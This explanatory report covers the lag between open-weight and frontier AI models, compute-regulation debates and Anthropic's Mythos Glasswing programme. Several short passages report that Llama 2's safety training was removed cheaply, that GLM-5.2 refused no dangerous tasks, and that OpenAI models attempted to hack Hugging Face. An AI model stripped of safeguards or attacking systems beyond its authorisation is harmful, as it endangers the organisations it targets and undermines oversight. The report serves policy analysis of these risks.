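Private benchmarks show a longer lag than public ones, probably because some developers train their models to do well on public benchmarks. On both kinds, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Private benchmarks may overstate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose versions can perform slightly worse. For general capabilities, a lag of six to ten months is more plausible than three or four.

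AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025, but a lag of a few months can still be a large gap in capability if the best models have just improved quickly. The open-weight models AISI tested matched closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged one of the same open-weight models, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

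The measured gap between models also depends on the test. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a benchmark for finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Epoch AI's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. They don't predict how long today's frontier capabilities will take to become freely available.

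### What runs on a consumer graphics card

Many open-weight models are too large to run at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even compressed to about half a byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of nearly 50 top gaming cards.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and could hold a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models of that size and another to frontier models, and measured the average distance between them:

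| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, people's preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

The lag in everyday use may be longer, since developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. The calculation also assumes that the model handles about 8,000 tokens at a time. Some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, and the memory needed for that would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. Epoch AI's list of its open-weight research includes no newer estimate for consumer cards, and the lag estimate covers no models from 2026.

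Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given average score fell about tenfold in a year. This reduces the resources needed to run a model, not those needed to train one. The scores come from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, so they too leave out recent progress.

Small models can already do some harmful things well. Puri, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on politics than a human control group. He also estimated the computing needs of online fraud and disinformation campaigns and concluded that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. His estimate covers the volume of material a computer could generate, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough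 to carry out such campaigns successfully.

### Use through a company's service

Customers can avoid the lag entirely by paying for a service that offers a frontier model on the day it comes out. The price per token for a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

A company that keeps a model's weights private decides who gets access. It can monitor customers, ban them or withdraw the model, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the weights. Companies sometimes restrict their most capable models to a few customers or don't release them at all. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Chinese company Z.ai had at first given GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By October, Epoch AI had ranked it as the top open-weight model for hacking.

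### Cheaper training or published weights?

No study has measured how much of this spread comes from the access effect rather than from companies' decisions to release models. For people with little money, those decisions matter more.

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a gaming card. It scored about as well as o1-mini, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, which would cost nearly $3 million at the early 2024 prices used above. Someone who spent $2,500 on training instead of on a card could have paid for less than a thousandth of that. If compute efficiency rises 4.5-fold a year, they would have to wait between four and five years to train such a model on that budget. Better algorithms helped OpenAI fit these capabilities into a small model, but people can use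 them at home because OpenAI published the weights.

Developers with far more money also seem to catch up faster than the access effect alone would allow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 11 times as much training compute as Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Making up that difference would take 27 months if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 16 months if they improved sixfold. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, against GPT-5's 150.

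This comparison is rough because the figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative and the index may overrate open-weight models. But if it is approximately right, Moonshot must have gained a lot from something other than the field's general progress. It may have copied methods, trained on stronger models' outputs or used its compute better than OpenAI did.

Theft is another way to avoid the cost of training. Anyone who stole a company's unpublished weights would need only the hardware to run the model. The lag estimates don't reflect theft because they cover only models that developers have made available.

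Without releases, distillation or theft, smaller actors would have to wait until they could afford to train a model with a given capability themselves. The access effect therefore indicates the longest they are likely to wait. How much sooner they get the capability depends largely on company policy, which can change quickly. Baidu began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered between open and closed ones. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, everyone who relies on their models would immediately start to fall further behind, even if training kept getting cheaper at the same rate.

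## What the argument implies for governments and compute regulation

A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability away from certain people can do little to control algorithms or model weights once they are published, because anyone can copy them. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest AI input to regulate because chips are physical objects.

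In their terms, compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. A cluster for training frontier models contains tens of thousands of chips and can use as much power as tens of thousands of US homes, so it is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Regulators can count chips and look up how fast they run. A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the most advanced chips, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

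Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison fails in one respect, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, illustrates the problem in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by imagining a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

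### Relative and absolute capability

Compute regulation works best when a capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive and the work requires a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that all three conditions are slowly weakening. They argue that how much this matters depends on whether regulators care about relative or absolute capability.

A regulator concerned with relative capability wants to oversee the best current models, whatever they can do. As long as bigger training runs produce better models, only a few rich developers will train the best ones, and the regulator can find those developers through their compute. A regulator concerned with absolute capability wants to oversee every model that can, for example, help a novice make a pathogen. This regulator has more developers to watch every year, and they may eventually include individuals. Toner makes the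 same distinction between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets", and puts hacking and bioweapons in the second group.

A fixed compute threshold suits neither purpose for long. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. At the early 2024 prices used above, such a run would cost about $530 million. If algorithms improve threefold a year and overall compute efficiency improves 4.5-fold, a developer could train an equally good model five years later for less than $300,000, using about 4 × 10^23 operations, which is far below the threshold.

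A compute threshold would have to fall threefold a year to keep covering the same capability, but rise about fivefold a year, in line with the largest training runs, to keep covering only the frontier. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, but regulators still have to decide whether they are trying to follow a fixed capability or the frontier.

Compute also limits how many copies of a model someone can run. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could use this limit to stop large-scale harmful deployments quickly, even after many people have the model. This would not stop small deployments, and Puri's estimates for fraud and disinformation suggest that many harmful campaigns could run on consumer hardware.

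### What compute rules miss

Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 need. The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because they might be used to design weapons. A threshold that low can also burden harmless research.

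Published weights are another gap. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics processor, and the model then answered most harmful requests. Some newer models don't require even that. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026).

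Developers may also learn to split a training run across many small data centres, or even across large numbers of gaming cards. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered training on gaming cards technically infeasible but saw no fundamental barrier to it. Actors denied chips can smuggle them, rent them through the cloud or use a larger number of slower ones. Over time, export controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, other governments would lose their leverage.

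Sastry and colleagues worry most about the power that compute controls would create. A government that could switch off chips remotely could stop a catastrophic training run, but it could also use the switch against its opponents, and hackers might gain access to it. Requiring several parties to approve each large run would prevent any one of them from starting it alone, but would also give each a veto. Companies might also try to use the rules against their competitors. Sastry and colleagues would therefore reserve compute controls for harms so large that punishment or compensation afterwards would be inadequate.

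They also advise governments to exempt consumer hardware, which would leave most computing unaffected. They estimate that in 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. But the exemption means that a growing number of risky capabilities will become achievable on what they call "ungovernable" compute. They propose using the larger, governable clusters to develop defences before that happens.

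### The critical period

That plan depends on the length of what Pilz and colleagues call the "critical period," the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless actors. They build their policy advice around this period.

Large compute investors will probably be the first to train a model with a dangerous capability, so they should test for it and tell governments what they find. Governments can then estimate who will be able to reproduce it, and how soon. Before others reproduce it, governments can restrict other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment or made-to-order DNA, and pay leading developers to build defensive tools. Developers should avoid publishing the model's weights, because that would give others the capability sooner.

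Things can go wrong at every stage. A developer that doesn't test thoroughly may learn of a dangerous capability only after outsiders have found it. Companies may not build defences without a contract, since protecting the public doesn't necessarily earn them money. The defences can also be intrusive. An AI system that protects a network may need the authority to act on it without human approval, and one that protects people from manipulation may have to read their private messages.

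The case for AI-based defence depends on the performance effect. The leader's better model could find and help fix security flaws before a weaker developer's model can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have an advantage even near a performance ceiling, because they can run many more copies.

### When a better model is not enough

A better model helps defenders only if they can turn its advantage into protection. In software they often can, because nobody can exploit a flaw once users have installed the patch. This may be harder in biology, where Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

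*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in some software too. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, but power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years or decades, because operators may be unable to interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software may no longer exist.

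The leader's advantage matters least when most of the harm comes from crossing a fixed threshold. If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the danger begins when a malicious person gets that model, and it remains even if the leading models are by then far more capable. Better performance adds little to the attack, much as a chess program that already beats every human gains little from improving. Better performance helps the defence only if it leads to something like a faster vaccine. Much of the useful preparation, such as stockpiling protective equipment, doesn't need a better model.

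If a capability favours attackers, Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to restrict its development or spread directly. Since nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will do so, they want governments to prepare the means to restrict them in advance. Heim and Pilz describe limits on irresponsible actors' access to compute as a way to "buy time". A coordinated pause by leading developers could also buy time, but only while few others can train models with such capabilities, so a longer pause would need more developers to take part.

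### States and individuals

Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader's advantage is largest against individuals, while an authoritarian state or an irresponsible company with enough money could train models much closer to the frontier. For a rough comparison using their framework, suppose compute efficiency rises 4.5-fold a year and a leader spends $1 billion on a training run. A state with $100 million to spend could train an equally good model after about a year and a half, and an individual with $10,000 could do so after 7.7 years.

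Staying ahead is therefore a difficult way to defend against a state, especially one that can steal the leader's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that US companies could protect their weights from a superpower without crippling themselves, partly because the companies rely on foreign researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring rival states by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and using controls on chips and weights mainly against terrorists and small hostile states.

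Compute controls are better suited to constraining states than terrorists. A state that wants to train a model near the frontier needs a large, visible cluster and thousands of chips that few companies can make. It also has the best means of evading controls, including smuggling networks and its own chip industry, so controls are more likely to slow it down than to stop it.

For individuals who use published models, the 7.7-year wait shrinks to the four to seven months that AISI found for hacking. A rule against publishing certain weights could therefore delay a terrorist group longer than any rule on chips could. It would need the cooperation of every country with a leading open-weight developer, including China.

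### Restricting access or adapting to it

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny terrorists dangerous AI much as governments deny them fissile material. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences and report every transfer, and chips could disable themselves after crossing a border without authorisation. Developers would secure their weights against terrorists and insiders. Countries would agree not to publish models that match expert virologists.

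This is attractive because of how much harm one failure could cause. A pathogen copies itself, so a small group could start a worldwide disaster, and a defence that works most of the time might not be good enough. They report that some models without safeguards already outperform experts on several virology tests.

Toner accepts the danger but doubts that restrictions can last. Controls designed for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips can't stop someone from connecting eight chips in a basement. She expects that trying to prevent that indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive.

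She proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers". These resemble the critical period but start earlier, when people can clearly foresee a capability, and end when it becomes widely available. Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier and delays in releasing weights make it end later, so she supports temporary restrictions. In her view, the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun by early 2025.

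Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive within a few years, or overhauling the security of power grids and hospitals could take too long. Someone might also discover a technique that makes already published models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, including Heim, describe adaptation in more detail in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They take a model's capabilities and availability as given and look for ways to prevent harmful use, block the initial harm or limit the damage. For an attack on a power grid, governments could agree to help each other prosecute hackers, operators could use AI to find and patch flaws, and hospitals could keep backup generators.

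These measures work no matter how an attacker got the model. They also don't restrict legitimate users, whereas removing virology from a model's knowledge would hinder students and doctors as well as terrorists. However, they can take too long to put in place. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Some damage may also be irreversible. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using adaptation alongside restrictions on models.

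In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about how long restrictions should last. The fall in training costs supports Toner's view of the long run, because a ban on publishing weights can't stop people from eventually training their own models. In the short run, an effective ban on releasing the most dangerous biological models could extend a delay of months to several years, which is a strong argument for the ban even if the delay can't be permanent.

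### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic put much of this sequence into practice in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave access only to selected technology and security firms. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic feared such models would make large-scale attacks more likely. The company called the programme Project Glasswing and said it was meant to give defenders a head start. The first partners included Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services.

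Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity within two months. The company then invited about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. By then, the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and getting patches installed, although many partners also used the model to write patches. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' concern about slow patching, and it means the 10,000 figure doesn't show how much safer the software became.

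Rivals caught up quickly on some measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, succeeded on 71.4% of AISI's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, Digital Today reported. In two of ten attempts, it also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. AISI estimates that the attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

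Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts after testers gave it initial network access, and that Moonshot later published the weights. On this test, defenders had less than four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the first signs of a comparable capability in a model whose weights were about to be published.

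The leading US models kept their lead for longer on a harder test, where they produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 produced none, The Decoder reported. The Last Ones also has no active defenders, so completing it doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

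For open-weight models, developers' decisions affected the timing only slightly. In August, Z.ai postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios. Developers and governments have more room to make later decisions when weights are private. The US government has since ordered all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended.

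Restricted access also disadvantages everyone outside the programme. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers will probably need the most advanced security tools, but it had invited only about 200 organisations by June. Open-weight models can help the rest. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's publicity in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over fears of disinformation and spam that society later learned to live with. The article accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified.

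By the end of the year, the leading models could break into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Pilz, Heim and Brown described this pattern, in which the leader already has a more dangerous capability by the time others reach the previous one. Defenders with access to the newest models can use them to look for weaknesses, but they now have to prepare for this newer capability to spread while still patching the flaws that Mythos Preview found.
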